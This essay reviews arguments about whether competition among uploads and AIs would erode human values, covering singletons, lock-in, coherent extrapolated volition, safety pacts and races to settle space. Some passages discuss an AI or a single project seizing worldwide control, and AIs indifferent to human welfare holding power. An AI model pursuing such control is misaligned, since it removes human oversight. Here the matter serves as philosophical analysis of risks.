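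Uploads would make such control easier. Shulman notes that copies of one saved mind could staff a police force with one officer for every resident. The officers could protect a liberal constitution or enforce permanent totalitarianism equally well, and replacing them regularly would stop them from developing doubts. Assadi cites a similar warning from the economist Bryan Caplan that a totalitarian world state would have no rivals to keep up with, so it could safely stagnate. Its leaders could follow the rule "Avoid all change", which is easier to apply than a rule against only the changes that threaten the regime.

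A good singleton might reduce the danger by keeping many different societies within it, as Bostrom suggests. This would preserve some room for experiment and comparison. The arrangement offers weaker protection than independent states do, because the singleton could end it whenever its leaders or goals changed.

Hanson's objection applies even to a world government that is not tyrannical. Assadi summarises his view that organisms, firms, software and legal systems all tend to rot as they age. Rivals usually replace those that have decayed, but nothing could replace a world government. In a reply to Alexander, Hanson argued that competition at the largest scale has so far been the only reliable remedy for systems that rot or destroy themselves. He added that central rulers might refuse to let civilisation spread to places they could not control. He would consider gambling on a single AI ruler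 only if every other path were almost sure to lead to a worthless future, and he sees no good evidence of that.

Hanson and Bostrom both extrapolate well beyond the available evidence. History gives Hanson some support, but there has never been a world government, so nobody knows how quickly one would decay or whether it could repair itself. Bostrom's argument is about what happens once creatures can copy or redesign their own minds, and almost all the evidence about competition comes from creatures without that ability.

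Carlsmith is more concerned about the thinking that leads people to want a Gardener. Many people who fear AI imagine a machine that takes over the universe to pursue its own goals. If they want a power with better goals to take over first, they object only to the machine's values and accept taking over in itself. Carlsmith thinks history justifies much more suspicion of taking over. People often want power for its own sake and invent noble reasons for it, and well-meaning attempts to plan whole economies or perfect cities have gone wrong. Societies developed individual rights and checks on power partly in response to such failures.

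He also explains why this suspicion can fade when people imagine superhuman intelligence. Today someone might support another person for president because that person is wiser. If everybody could become equally wise and expert, the only important difference between candidates would be their values, and each person would tend to trust their own values most. Carlsmith takes the risk from AI seriously and doesn't rule out control. He thinks the case for a Gardener also depends on factual questions, such as how poorly good values fare in competition and to what extent more intelligent beings would coordinate without a ruler.

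### Locking in mistakes

A singleton could be kind and competent and still preserve a serious moral error. This could happen through lock-in, a state in which the values or institutions that govern the world can no longer be changed. At present, values change partly because leaders die and their successors disagree with them. Drawing on a 2022 paper by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, Assadi explains how advanced AI could remove this source of change. AI systems need not age, they could use error correction to preserve a detailed record of someone's values, and their operators might be able to reset them if their goals began to drift.

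Assadi lists these abilities among the reasons humanity might manage to choose its future, but they would preserve a bad choice just as well. Rulers in 1700 with such systems could have used them to protect slavery indefinitely.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has examined how soon this could become possible. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill responds to the common objection that, extinction aside, the effects of present actions will fade over long periods. His summary, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, lists developments that could make those effects last, including AI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power, space settlement and the first immortal beings. He thinks we are fairly likely to develop such mechanisms within our lifetimes, though he is not very confident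 that the events will occur.

One possible compromise is a temporary singleton, which would guide the world through the arrival of uploads or advanced AI and then dissolve itself. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) identifies a problem he calls "lock-in escape velocity", in which a short period of entrenchment leads to a longer one. For example, a world government with ten secure years might build a surveillance system that kept it secure for another fifty, then use those fifty years to make its rule permanent. Its promise to step down would give little assurance unless someone outside the government could enforce it, and by definition no one outside a singleton can.

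A singleton might also emerge without people having agreed to create it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, which MacAskill wrote with Rose Hadshar in January 2026, considers an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely rapid AI progress. If one project moved far enough ahead, it could determine what happened next worldwide. It might give power back by publishing its models or handing them to political leaders, but that would be the project's own decision. The risk is greater the faster progress is, the longer it lasts and the more one project controls it.

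Rejecting a singleton would not guarantee an open future, because competition could lock in its own results. A more modest proposal is a singleton that controls only copying and the seizure of resources, and leaves people free to change their minds about everything else. To subsidise conscious minds and tax those that had given up consciousness, even this singleton would have to tell them apart, and theories of consciousness disagree about whether uploads are conscious. If it adopted the wrong theory, it could tax conscious minds to support unconscious ones, with no rival society to reveal the mistake.

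## Proposals to guide change by what people would want on reflection

A singleton that could halt competition would still have to decide which changes in values to allow. If it froze its founders' values, it would preserve their mistakes too. The Arbital article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of the ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence. They might have told it to arrange glorious deaths in battle, and everyone since would have had to live with that instruction. But if values change freely, competition or accident could remove things that nobody would knowingly give up.

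The Greeks could have asked their machine to predict what people would believe in a thousand years, and to act on that. But the prediction would include errors as well as discoveries. In Arbital's example, people might try to improve their own brains and accidentally leave themselves in permanent bliss. The Greeks needed a way to tell whether later values were better without already knowing which values were better. The article judges a change by its cause, and counts it as progress if it comes from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better.

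### From what people choose to what they would want

This standard comes from coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to guide a powerful AI by what humanity would want if it knew more and had reflected further. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduces it with the example of Fred, who must choose between two boxes. Fred picks box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In another sense, then, Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition, and working it out means asking what Fred would choose if he knew more.

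Greater knowledge is one of four conditions. Another is that people "thought faster", which also covers thinking for longer and more cleverly. For example, someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler way after thinking for another week.

The imagined versions of people should also be more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others. His real motive is hatred, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. If he hated Steve less, the plan would horrify him, so his volition does not include the murder. Finally, the imagined people should have "grown up farther together", because people develop their moral views partly through contact with one another.

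The last condition could reintroduce competition, since ideas compete for attention in any society, and Alexander worries that ideas nobody would endorse may win. Yudkowsky replies that people could choose which social influences to leave out, such as the most appealing trash television. This makes the process partly circular, because people's wishes help determine how the AI works out their wishes. He accepts the circularity and requires only that people would still approve of the method after applying it.

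Yudkowsky also distinguishes three distances between a person's present view and their extrapolated one. At a short distance, the person would agree as soon as someone explained the extrapolated view. At a medium distance, they would agree only after long education and argument, and at a long distance they would find the view incomprehensible. He thinks people who help their friends should keep to short distances, because humans guess badly and are too ready to interfere with others for those others' own good.

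### What happens when people disagree

Wishes cohere, in Yudkowsky's sense, when many extrapolated people strongly agree and few strongly object. Unlike in a majority vote, a weak, confused preference among 60% of humanity could lose to a strong, clear one among 10%. Yudkowsky also thinks it should take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecake.

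Where people's wishes do not cohere, the AI should leave the matter alone. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would object to being turned into paperclips, but people might never agree on pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the paperclips and let people choose their own toppings. If the whole extrapolation proved too chaotic, the AI should shut down safely instead of guessing. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity might turn out to have no wishes in common.

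He has some reasons to expect agreement. Many disputes rest on factual mistakes or poor reasoning, which the first two conditions would correct. Hatred also tends to cancel out, since groups that hate each other want opposite things, whereas people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King wished everyone well. This makes agreement on helping people more likely, but gives little reason to expect agreement on what a good life contains.

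Limited agreement might still be enough to prevent the losses Bostrom fears. If nearly everyone would reject a world without consciousness, the AI could rule it out and leave people to disagree about art and religion. The AI would need the power of a singleton to enforce that ban.

### Why it is only a starting process

Yudkowsky calls his proposal an "initial dynamic", a process that runs first and whose main purpose is to determine what should replace it. Humanity might prefer a constitution, a different AI or no AI at all. He distrusts fixed lists of moral principles because whoever writes them could be wrong, and says that if he wrote down ten rights, at least three would be mistakes.

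This is also why he starts from humanity as a whole instead of giving each person an AI that follows their own volition. A collective process could later hand decisions to individuals, but separate individual processes could not redesign the rules between them, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent.

The programmers might want to see the outcome before it takes effect and be able to veto it, but a veto could block moral progress. An American from 1800 who saw the country in 2000 might recoil from interracial marriage, and Yudkowsky expects even a good future to contain something that horrifies us. Because a process that nobody checked could also do terrible harm, he considers appointing a "Last Judge", one broad-minded person who would look at the outcome and answer only yes or no.

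A process that worked as designed could still produce something cruel. Yudkowsky imagines that 80% of people turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation. They might allow anyone with enough computing power to create innocent conscious beings and torture them. He admits that this is possible, but refuses to add a bill of rights because that would impose the programmers' values on everyone else.

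An Arbital page later proposed a fallback. The AI would also extrapolate what the project's contributors would want. If they would reject humanity's result, the AI would try again, leaving out any part of a person's extrapolated will that would disregard others if it had unchecked power. If they would reject that result too, the AI would shut down. This offers some protection against a cruel majority, but it gives the contributors a special power, which weakens the proposal's claim to treat everyone alike.

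### What Yudkowsky has said since

Yudkowsky has become more doubtful about carrying out the plan. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he calls it unworkable for a first attempt at human-level AI because he thinks human values are too complicated to teach a machine correctly on the first try. The Arbital article proposes using the first such AI for a limited task that removes the immediate danger, and leaving a later AI to work out what people would want on reflection.

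In 2023 he added a note to that article about a flaw that Thomas Cederborg had found in one way of combining people's wishes. Suppose extrapolated people bargain over the future, and a lottery makes one of them dictator if they fail to agree. Suppose also that 1% of them sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Even if every other possible dictator would create heaven, the lottery is worth this much to the other 99%:

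0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01.

That is slightly worse than nothing. The 1% could therefore demand control of all the world's resources in return for doing no harm, and the others would be better off accepting. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should start from such a lottery. He adds that anyone who might miss the flaw, possibly including himself, isn't smart enough to implement the proposal. He also thinks unenhanced humans probably shouldn't try, even if they have a long time to deliberate.

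### Whether the fragility of value applies to human descendants

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that unguided change is so dangerous because any future without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" will contain almost nothing of worth. Metamorals, as he uses the term, are roughly the standards people use to improve their morals.

Yudkowsky imagines minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. Without boredom, a mind might replay its best experience forever. A mind that wanted only the feeling of friendship or discovery might never have a friend or discover anything. A mind that didn't value experience might make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, like the modules in Bostrom's outsourcing scenario. He is unsure whether this last case is possible.

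The claim is about "any Future", so it covers human as well as machine successors. Yudkowsky would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he could not imagine, as long as their values had developed from ours in the right way. Human descent does not guarantee this, since uploads of human minds would fail his test if a series of profitable edits removed their dislike of repetition. But his examples are mostly artificial minds, and he does not estimate how likely humans are to lose their values. The essay therefore supports the parity argument's claim that humans could lose what matters, but it does not show that they are as likely to do so as AIs.

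*Value is Fragile* also addresses the hope that selection would preserve boredom because boredom is useful. An efficient mind needs to explore until it has found good options, but it can then repeat the best one almost all the time. Wanting novelty for its own sake, as humans do, is only one way to make a mind explore, so selection need not preserve it.

*On the fragility of values* offers a partial reply. It argues that values are fragile when someone first defines them but fairly robust once a mind's goal includes their full definition. Under certain assumptions, a mind that pursued human values together with some unrelated goal could still run a good world. If so, people who acquire strange new tastes may be much less dangerous than people who lose old ones. This does little to answer Bostrom and Alexander, who mainly fear loss.

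### Safety pacts between uploads

Bostrom has suggested a smaller safeguard, a "safety pact", in which someone who plans to modify their own mind lets trusted agents reverse the change if their earlier self would have rejected it. This does not require a model of all humanity.

Suppose an upload called Mira works as a translator and finds that thinking about her friends distracts her. She decides to weaken her attachment to them during working hours. Before the edit, she saves a copy of herself and authorises three friends to restore it if two of them judge that she would have refused the change had she foreseen the result. Six months later she earns more, has stopped calling anyone and says she has never been happier. Her happiness doesn't settle whether she would have refused, because the edit may have caused it. Her friends run the saved copy and show it what has happened. It tells them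 that she wanted to concentrate better and never meant to lose her friends, so they restore the copy.

The edited Mira might object that this ends her life as she now is. The pact favours the earlier Mira because she set the terms. Coherent extrapolated volition gives more weight to what an improved later self would say. Yudkowsky suspects that people who routinely modified themselves would treat foreseeable regret about a modification much like Fred's regret at choosing the wrong box. Giving the earlier self a veto could also undo moral growth, as a veto for the American of 1800 could. The friends could reduce this risk by first explaining to the copy whatever the edited Mira had learned.

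A pact would work less well against the long series of small trades that McCluskey describes. If each edit reduced the time Mira wanted to spend with her friends by 5%, twenty edits would leave about 36% of it. To notice the change, her friends would have to compare her with the first saved copy, not the latest. They might also have changed, especially if their own jobs rewarded the same edits.

A pact like this protects people from losing their values by mistake, but it does not stop selection. Uploads who never signed one could keep every profitable edit, take work from Mira and make more copies of themselves.

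### Distrust of other people and of one's later self

If value is fragile, even the values people would hold on reflection could threaten it. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith notes that some of his friends would accept futures that Yudkowsky considers worthless, such as endless repetition of one blissful experience. If these friends still accepted such futures after reflection, their values would be about as dangerous to Yudkowsky's as those of an AI that wanted paperclips.

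People with similar philosophies can diverge too. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, after subtracting suffering, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They agree on many everyday questions, but if they controlled the universe, classical utilitarians might fill it with bliss and negative utilitarians might empty it of life. Even two classical utilitarians could disagree about which kind of bliss is best.

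Yudkowsky has some trust in human hearts, but taken to its limit, the argument implies that each person can trust only their present self, which is the deeper atheism of the title. Carlsmith points out that someone's values may shift slightly after they read a book, fall in love or have indigestion, even if they have learned nothing that justifies the shift.

Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion, and he thinks a great many people would create a much better future than a machine that wanted paperclips. A commenter on the essay points out that every new person has somewhat different values and reduces everyone else's share of power, but doubts that life would be better for anyone if the world had 800 million people instead of eight billion. This is a good reply to the claim that adding beings with different values always makes things worse. It is less reassuring about the case Carlsmith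 mainly discusses, in which a single person or machine controls everything.

### Whether reflection would bring people together

If people's values converged on reflection, their present differences would matter much less. Carlsmith calls such convergence a "convenient" empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), part of its *Better Futures* series, examines the hypothesis in detail and is mostly pessimistic about it.

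There is some evidence for convergence. People with very different worldviews value health, wealth and freedom, and the World Values Survey has found that societies tend to become more secular and to value self-expression more as they grow richer. But health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people who agree on them can still disagree about what they are for. Agreement can also come from pressure. The Mormon Church ended polygamy in 1890 after the US government pushed it to, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

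Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles. Humanity has done little moral reflection so far, so people's present agreement is weak evidence that they would still agree after much more of it.

The deeper argument is about whether any moral truths are independent of people's opinions. If there are such truths, reflection might lead people to the same beliefs, but the truth could seem so alien that they refused to act on it. If there aren't, people who begin with different intuitions and reflect in different ways have no clear reason to reach the same conclusions. They would have to agree on many things, including what makes a life go well and how to trade one good against another.

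People might also ignore what their wiser selves would recommend. In an example from Forethought, someone who has bought their partner a birthday present might conclude, after countless years of reflection, that their partner's interests deserve no special weight. Few people would return the present because of that possibility.

These arguments are strongest against the hope that people will agree on the best possible future. Preventing a worthless future may take much less agreement, and Yudkowsky designed his process to need less agreement for a veto. William MacAskill has also raised his estimate of the future's expected value, if humanity survives, from less than 1% of what it could be to 5–10%. These estimates are personal judgements, and no experiment has come close to testing what people would want after the kind of reflection Yudkowsky describes.

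### Limited wants and shared power

Disagreement would do less harm if people needed only limited resources to satisfy their values. Forethought describes a case in which most people want a familiar kind of good society, while a minority wants as much total happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to the minority, and each group would get almost everything it wanted. A bargain would be harder if both groups wanted as many galaxies as possible for incompatible purposes.

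Great wealth might also make people more generous, since another house adds little to the life of someone who already has ten. But Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of the $800 billion they would earn from a 5% return on their roughly $16 trillion. This suggests that wealth alone won't make altruism dominant, though it doesn't show how billionaires would behave after long reflection. Some selfish wants also have no obvious limit, such as the wish to own more galaxies than a rival.

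Carlsmith puts more weight on sharing power. People have never had identical values, but they have often lived together because laws, incentives and the strength of others prevent any one person from controlling everything. This answer has the best evidence, since many societies already work this way. But that evidence comes from societies whose members need one another and are not vastly unequal in power. Carlsmith agrees that if AIs indifferent to human welfare held nearly all the power, people would probably fare badly even if no single AI ruled. He thinks those with good values need enough power to protect those values but do not need to control everything.

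Shared power also creates opportunities for extortion. In one of Forethought's examples, Alice threatens to mistreat animals unless Bob, who cares about them, gives her resources. If such threats were common, people who cared about others could lose much of what they had, and carrying out threats could destroy a great deal of value.

Sharing power has a further drawback for those who fear selection, because it leaves rivals free to compete. Forethought warns that evolutionary forces could determine the future even if nearly everyone held the same moral view. Those sharing power would therefore need what Assadi calls strong multilateral coordination, with enforceable limits on copying and self-modification.

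## Whether keeping good values is a competitive handicap

Bostrom and Alexander expect people who spend resources on care, leisure or conscious experience to lose ground to people who don't. This would end in catastrophe only if the disadvantage lasted. If good values slowed people down only slightly, or only for a while, people who held them could keep a large share of the future without a singleton to protect them. The most detailed work on this question is about space settlement, where distance and the speed of light limit what any competitor can gain.

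### A race to settle the stars

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models a race to colonise space, partly to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens. In the model, settlers send "seeds", probes that can each start a colony, towards "oases" such as stars. Each colony grows by using up local resources, then launches seeds of its own.

Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce property rights over an unsettled star, so whoever arrives first gets it. He also assumes that the settlers' values either differ from the start or change along the way, and that each colony can act on its own. He assumes technology has stopped improving, and the race to settle stars has lasted long enough for selection to determine who is still at the front.

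In the model, the number of daughter colonies that a colony at the front can expect is

G = R / (C × A),

where R is what the colony has left to spend after building a launcher, C is the cost of each seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. Suppose a colony waits until it can afford a million seeds, and one in 100,000 survives. It will have ten daughters. A rival that launches as soon as it can afford 100,000 seeds will have only one, but that daughter will set out earlier. If its descendants do the same at every star, they will pull steadily ahead.

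The winning strategy therefore has the highest average speed among those that keep G at 1 or more. At a stable front, each colony has exactly one surviving daughter on average and puts into speed all the resources it could have used for more daughters or anything else. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Settlers who fell behind but kept their ancestors' values would hurry after the front instead of building lasting civilisations.

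He lists several things the model leaves out, including slower waves of settlers with different preferences and the possibility that colonies might coordinate. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to an author who expected constant war in space, questions a more basic assumption. The reply attributes the urge to fill every niche to natural selection, which digital minds might leave behind because they would have no genes to pass on. But it also argues that a machine that wanted to build spaceships would easily defeat one that wanted paperclips and would fill the universe with its own values. That would still be selection, and Hanson's argument does not depend on genes.

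In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) later described a less barren outcome, in which some settlers give up the race and stay where they are. A lineage can leave a few settlers behind while losing almost no speed, so selection acts only weakly against this. He also assumes that even a moderately developed colony would be much easier to defend than to conquer. The regions behind the front would then be full of life, and their character would depend on which settlers the leaders had happened to leave there. He gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

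### The Eudaimonians and the Locusts

In 2012 Carl Shulman argued that good values need hardly slow a civilisation's expansion into space. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to settle an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible, and create much less happiness, or more suffering than happiness.

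Shulman thinks the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive because they can expand at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant galaxies available, and only then turn resources into good lives.

The Eudaimonians do have to carry their values with them, but a probe that copies itself already needs an AI to run it, astronomical records to steer by and a library of technology, which might take up many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Shulman suggests that instructions to create good lives later might add a billionth to this. Data storage would be a small part of the probe's mass, so the instructions might slow it by only a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light-years behind. Chance events, such as hitting a meteorite or meeting a wide gap between stars, would make a bigger difference.

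Shulman's argument depends on the reachable universe being finite. The universe is expanding, and distant galaxies recede faster than nearby ones, so probes can reach only those within a few billion light-years. Over that distance, a speed disadvantage of one part in a trillion can't build up to much. If free resources went on forever, it eventually would. After a trillion trillion light-years, the slower civilisation would be a trillion light-years behind, and the faster one would have surrounded it.

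The Eudaimonians must also keep their values during the journey. Living things make many errors when they reproduce, and a long race among mutating probes could turn some Eudaimonians into Locusts. But computers can compare several copies of the same data and correct the differences. Suppose each of three copies has an independent one-in-a-million chance of an error in a given instruction. A majority vote would get the instruction wrong only if at least two copies were faulty, which would happen about three times in a trillion. More copies would make such failures even rarer.

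Shulman also answers Hanson's wildfire scenario. The Eudaimonians would burn whole solar systems for extra speed too, as long as this gained them more resources than it used up. They would stop as unclaimed galaxies ran out and there was less to gain. The Locusts could still take half the universe, but an even split without waste might be half as good as a Eudaimonian monopoly.

### How much delay they could afford

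A simple calculation, which is not Shulman's, shows when a delay would matter. Suppose both civilisations expand at almost the speed of light, but the Eudaimonians are running L light-years behind. They will reach a distant star first only if it is more than L light-years closer to them than to the Locusts. If the civilisations began *d* light-years apart, the difference between the two distances ranges from −*d* to *d*, and for stars spread evenly over the sky every value in that range is equally common. The Eudaimonians' share of distant stars is therefore

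(*d* − L) / 2*d*, as long as L is no greater than *d*.

| How far behind the Eudaimonians are | Their share if the civilisations began 10 light-years apart |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.01 light-years | 49.95% |
| 1 light-year | 45% |
| 5 light-years | 25% |
| 10 light-years or more | 0% |

Even if Shulman's estimate were a hundred times too low, the Eudaimonians would get 45% of the most distant stars. If it were a thousand times too low, they would need good luck to get any of those stars, though they would still get some of the nearer ones.

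A late start could reduce a group's share of the stars far more than a heavy payload would. If two civilisations began a million light-years apart, one could launch a thousand years after the other and they would still divide the stars almost evenly. But two factions leaving the same solar system start from almost the same place, so one that spent ten years debating the ethics of settlement might find every star taken.

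This supports a distinction Jim Buhler draws in his 2023 post *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*. He expects selection within a civilisation to be much stronger than selection between civilisations, unless the civilisation locks in its values early. One commenter thinks even selection within a civilisation is fairly weak, because the people now trying to control advanced AI seem only somewhat greedier than average. Buhler replies that a race to settle space has not begun, so its effects would not be visible yet.

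The Eudaimonians could avoid some of the delay by launching their probes before debating what a good life is. Shulman points out that the probes could carry an instruction to obey orders sent later, instead of a full account of a good life. The risk is that someone else might learn to send those orders.

### Patience, mutation and defence

Hanson largely agreed with Shulman. He accepted that settlers who held much of the front at the start could end up with much of whatever remained unburned, provided they competed as hard as everyone else until they had fallen too far behind to matter. But he thought this would take great foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that it should be easier to program patience into a probe than to find a person who has it.

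Another commenter doubted that anyone would pay to launch probes whose benefits would go to strangers. Shulman replied that launching them would take a huge effort, and that few people would join if the probes' only purpose was to spread. More might join if the probes would later create something of value. This argument is plausible for the first launch, but it doesn't apply if a small group can afford to launch probes alone.

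How far values could drift during space settlement depends partly on the number of stops. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts Hanson's short hops with a long-range settlement plan that needs only a few generations of probes. Crossing ten billion light-years in hops of ten light-years would take a billion generations, but hops of a billion light-years would take only ten, giving selection very few chances to change values. Hanson's 2008 scenario assumes that no seed can reliably cover a million light-years in one trip, so the same crossing would take at least ten thousand generations.

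Mutation could also work against the Locusts. In an April 1998 email, Hanson found it plausible that the pioneers would produce mutant "squatters" who followed them and settled down, though he said it was unclear how much such probes would mutate. Error correction would prevent most accidental mutations on either side, but it would do much less to prevent deliberate changes, since a colony that decided to rewrite its goals could copy the new version just as accurately.

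Waiting to enjoy resources is also pointless if someone else can take them. One reader, commenting on Joe Carlsmith's 2025 *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, gives about an 80% chance that war in space would favour defenders. He argues that attackers would have to travel so far that whoever arrived first could stay fairly safe with few resources. On that estimate, letting Locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value. He admits that the most efficient large structures might be easy targets because they couldn't dodge. He also gives a roughly 40% chance that someone could trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space that would destroy everything it reached. If small groups could do that, holding territory would offer little protection.

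### Concerns that cannot wait

The Eudaimonians can postpone creating happiness, but someone who also wants to prevent suffering may have to act during the race. *Why we may expect our successors not to care about suffering* (Buhler, 2023) compares people with "humane values", who want happiness and want to avoid suffering, with "positive utilitarians", who want happiness and are indifferent to suffering.

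If the first group expanded without caution, it might cause *x* units of suffering for every ten units of value it created. Buhler calls *x*/10 its "disvalue penalty". To reduce the penalty, the group has to spend time and resources on being careful. The second group has a penalty of zero, so it can start expanding at once.

Some of this care has to come early. A civilisation that wants to avoid a terrible war needs a plan before it meets its rival. If the programs that run its probes can suffer, or if it plans its route with simulations that contain suffering minds, the harm happens during the journey. Such a civilisation would also have more to lose if an error or an attacker changed its values, because a slightly altered plan for creating pleasure might create pain instead.

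People with humane values could join the faster group and try to make it more careful. Buhler expects this to fail because they would slow the group down and lose influence to members who didn't. Those who stayed would be people who hadn't pushed very hard for caution.

How much good values slow settlers down depends on how often those values cause a delay. Once the settlers had designed a probe that doesn't suffer, they could copy it with no further delay. But a one-day inspection at each of a million stops would put them about 2,700 years behind. The handicap also depends on how they weigh suffering against happiness. Shulman doubted that probes would contain much suffering, since most of their mass would be fuel, engines and shielding. Settlers willing to accept a little suffering for the sake of much more happiness could therefore keep up, but those who refused to cause any might not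 launch at all.

Buhler finds some of Shulman's assumptions poorly supported, but he agrees that selection against people who simply want to fill the stars with happiness could be weak. He is deeply uncertain how strongly competition would select against concern for suffering. If he is right, competition might preserve a wish for happiness and still remove much of what most people mean by care.

### Copying a rival's strategy

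The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano set out a more general form of Shulman's point in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that a group of humans could match whatever an AI with unwanted goals and similar resources could do to influence the distant future. They would gain about as much "flexible influence", meaning power they could later use for whatever they wanted. The name comes from a proof that, in certain two-player games where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a sure way to win. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method to win.

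Christiano discusses one exception, impatience. People who care less than others about the distant future will have less influence over it. He expects them to suffer a single loss at the start and to compete on equal terms afterwards. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of his proposals, replied that a single loss could still forfeit much of the universe's potential value. He also argued that an AI that deferred to its users would repeat their mistakes, and that people can't copy a plan too subtle for them to understand. Christiano answered that they wouldn't have to understand it, because they could ask an AI to gain resources for them and make sure they stayed in control. But he added, as a further exception, that people might hand their resources to an AI whose goals they had misjudged.

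Carlsmith adds several more possible handicaps. An honest agent may refuse to lie or steal when its rival does both. Humans may have to protect their fragile bodies, or use resources to keep their values from drifting when a competitor does not. Some values may be easier than others to spread by persuasion, and careless agents may get ahead while careful ones are still thinking.

He also thinks Alexander's essay on Moloch treats two kinds of competition as one. In an arms race, both sides would rather spend less, so they have a reason to agree on limits. A machine that wants paperclips would also rather keep a galaxy than burn it for a little extra speed, so the Eudaimonians could make a deal with it. The Locusts would refuse, because they value burning the galaxy for its own sake.

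If the Eudaimonians can't make a deal, they can copy the Locusts and burn galaxies for speed too. This might preserve their share, but the total left could be very small. Shulman expects the burning to stop once there is little left to gain, which limits the damage if a small amount of fuel provides most of the available speed. If each extra galaxy added another 1% to their speed, both sides might burn nearly everything before the race ended.

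Carlsmith admits that he chose the Locusts because they are an especially difficult opponent, and that many bad values would have handicaps of their own. But he thinks competition pushes agents to become more like the Locusts, since those who come to want power for its own sake may gain an advantage. He concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways, and that the best futures would probably require some limits on agents like the Locusts.

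### When kindness is an advantage

Good values might also help their holders compete. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that love and kindness evolved because groups that cooperate can defeat individuals who don't. Anger helps too, because it makes people punish cheats. If he is right, competition produced many of the values that Bostrom and Alexander expect it to destroy.

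Millidge says this works only under certain conditions. The competitors need roughly equal power, so that several together can stop any one of them. They must be able to gain from trade and remember who cheated them, and they must be unable to calculate every consequence. A rule against stealing is useful to people because they can't tell which thefts would go unpunished, and a mind that could tell wouldn't need the rule.

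Uploads and AIs might not meet these conditions. If they could inspect one another's minds, they could cooperate without anything like loyalty. They might also merge instead of trading, or grow so unequal that the strongest needed no allies. Even if every condition held, the argument would mainly apply to kindness between useful partners. Carlsmith doubts that kindness would extend to the weak, who have little to offer in return. The argument also gives no direct reason to expect that leisure or consciousness would survive.

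### Who can afford to wait

Shulman and Bostrom can both be right, because they describe agents that hold and pursue their values differently. Agents lose little if they can postpone pursuing what they care about, keep their values stable in the meantime and defend what they win. They lose much more if they have to use resources on their values while they compete, or if those values change along the way.

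Humans mostly fit the second description. They need rest and company while they work, and a parent can't postpone caring for a child until every galaxy has been claimed. They also pass their values on imperfectly, so a plan that took a thousand generations would depend on descendants who might no longer want its result. People could get around some of this by having machines compete for them, much as, in Carlsmith's example, a parent hires a security guard to protect their children and the guard's work serves the parent's values. This would work only if the machines reliably served their owners and the owners' goals for them didn't gradually change.

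Uploads could fit the first description much better. They could store their values, check them for errors and switch themselves off for a billion years without getting bored. But the uploads in Bostrom's scenarios spend resources on friendship and leisure during their working lives. In the earlier example, eudaemonic uploads spend a tenth of their surplus on leisure, a hundred billion times the trillionth that Shulman allows for. They could spend less by postponing leisure, but an upload that can edit itself can also remove its wish to return to leisure. It would have to make that edit difficult before the competition began.

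They would also need to know when to stop. Settlers in space can stop once no unclaimed galaxies remain within reach, provided they can defend what they have, but there is no such point for uploads competing for the same computers.

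## What history and present-day competition show

Nobody has yet observed uploads competing, so evidence about what competition does to human wishes has to come from history and from the AI systems companies already train and sell. The largest historical case is the change from foraging to farming.

### How farming displaced foraging

Assadi describes the change as a contest between communities. Farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers usually won when they fought foragers for territory. The foragers moved away, died or took up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer.

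Assadi calls this outcome unchosen because nobody was in a position to choose it. A band that disliked farming could refuse to farm, but refusing did not stop its neighbours from multiplying, and Stone Age people had no means of agreeing on a rule across a continent. Jared Diamond called agriculture "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, since no one made the decision. He objects to competition that serves nobody's purpose, as the struggle between farmers and foragers did, rather than to competition that a society sets up on purpose, such as markets or elections.

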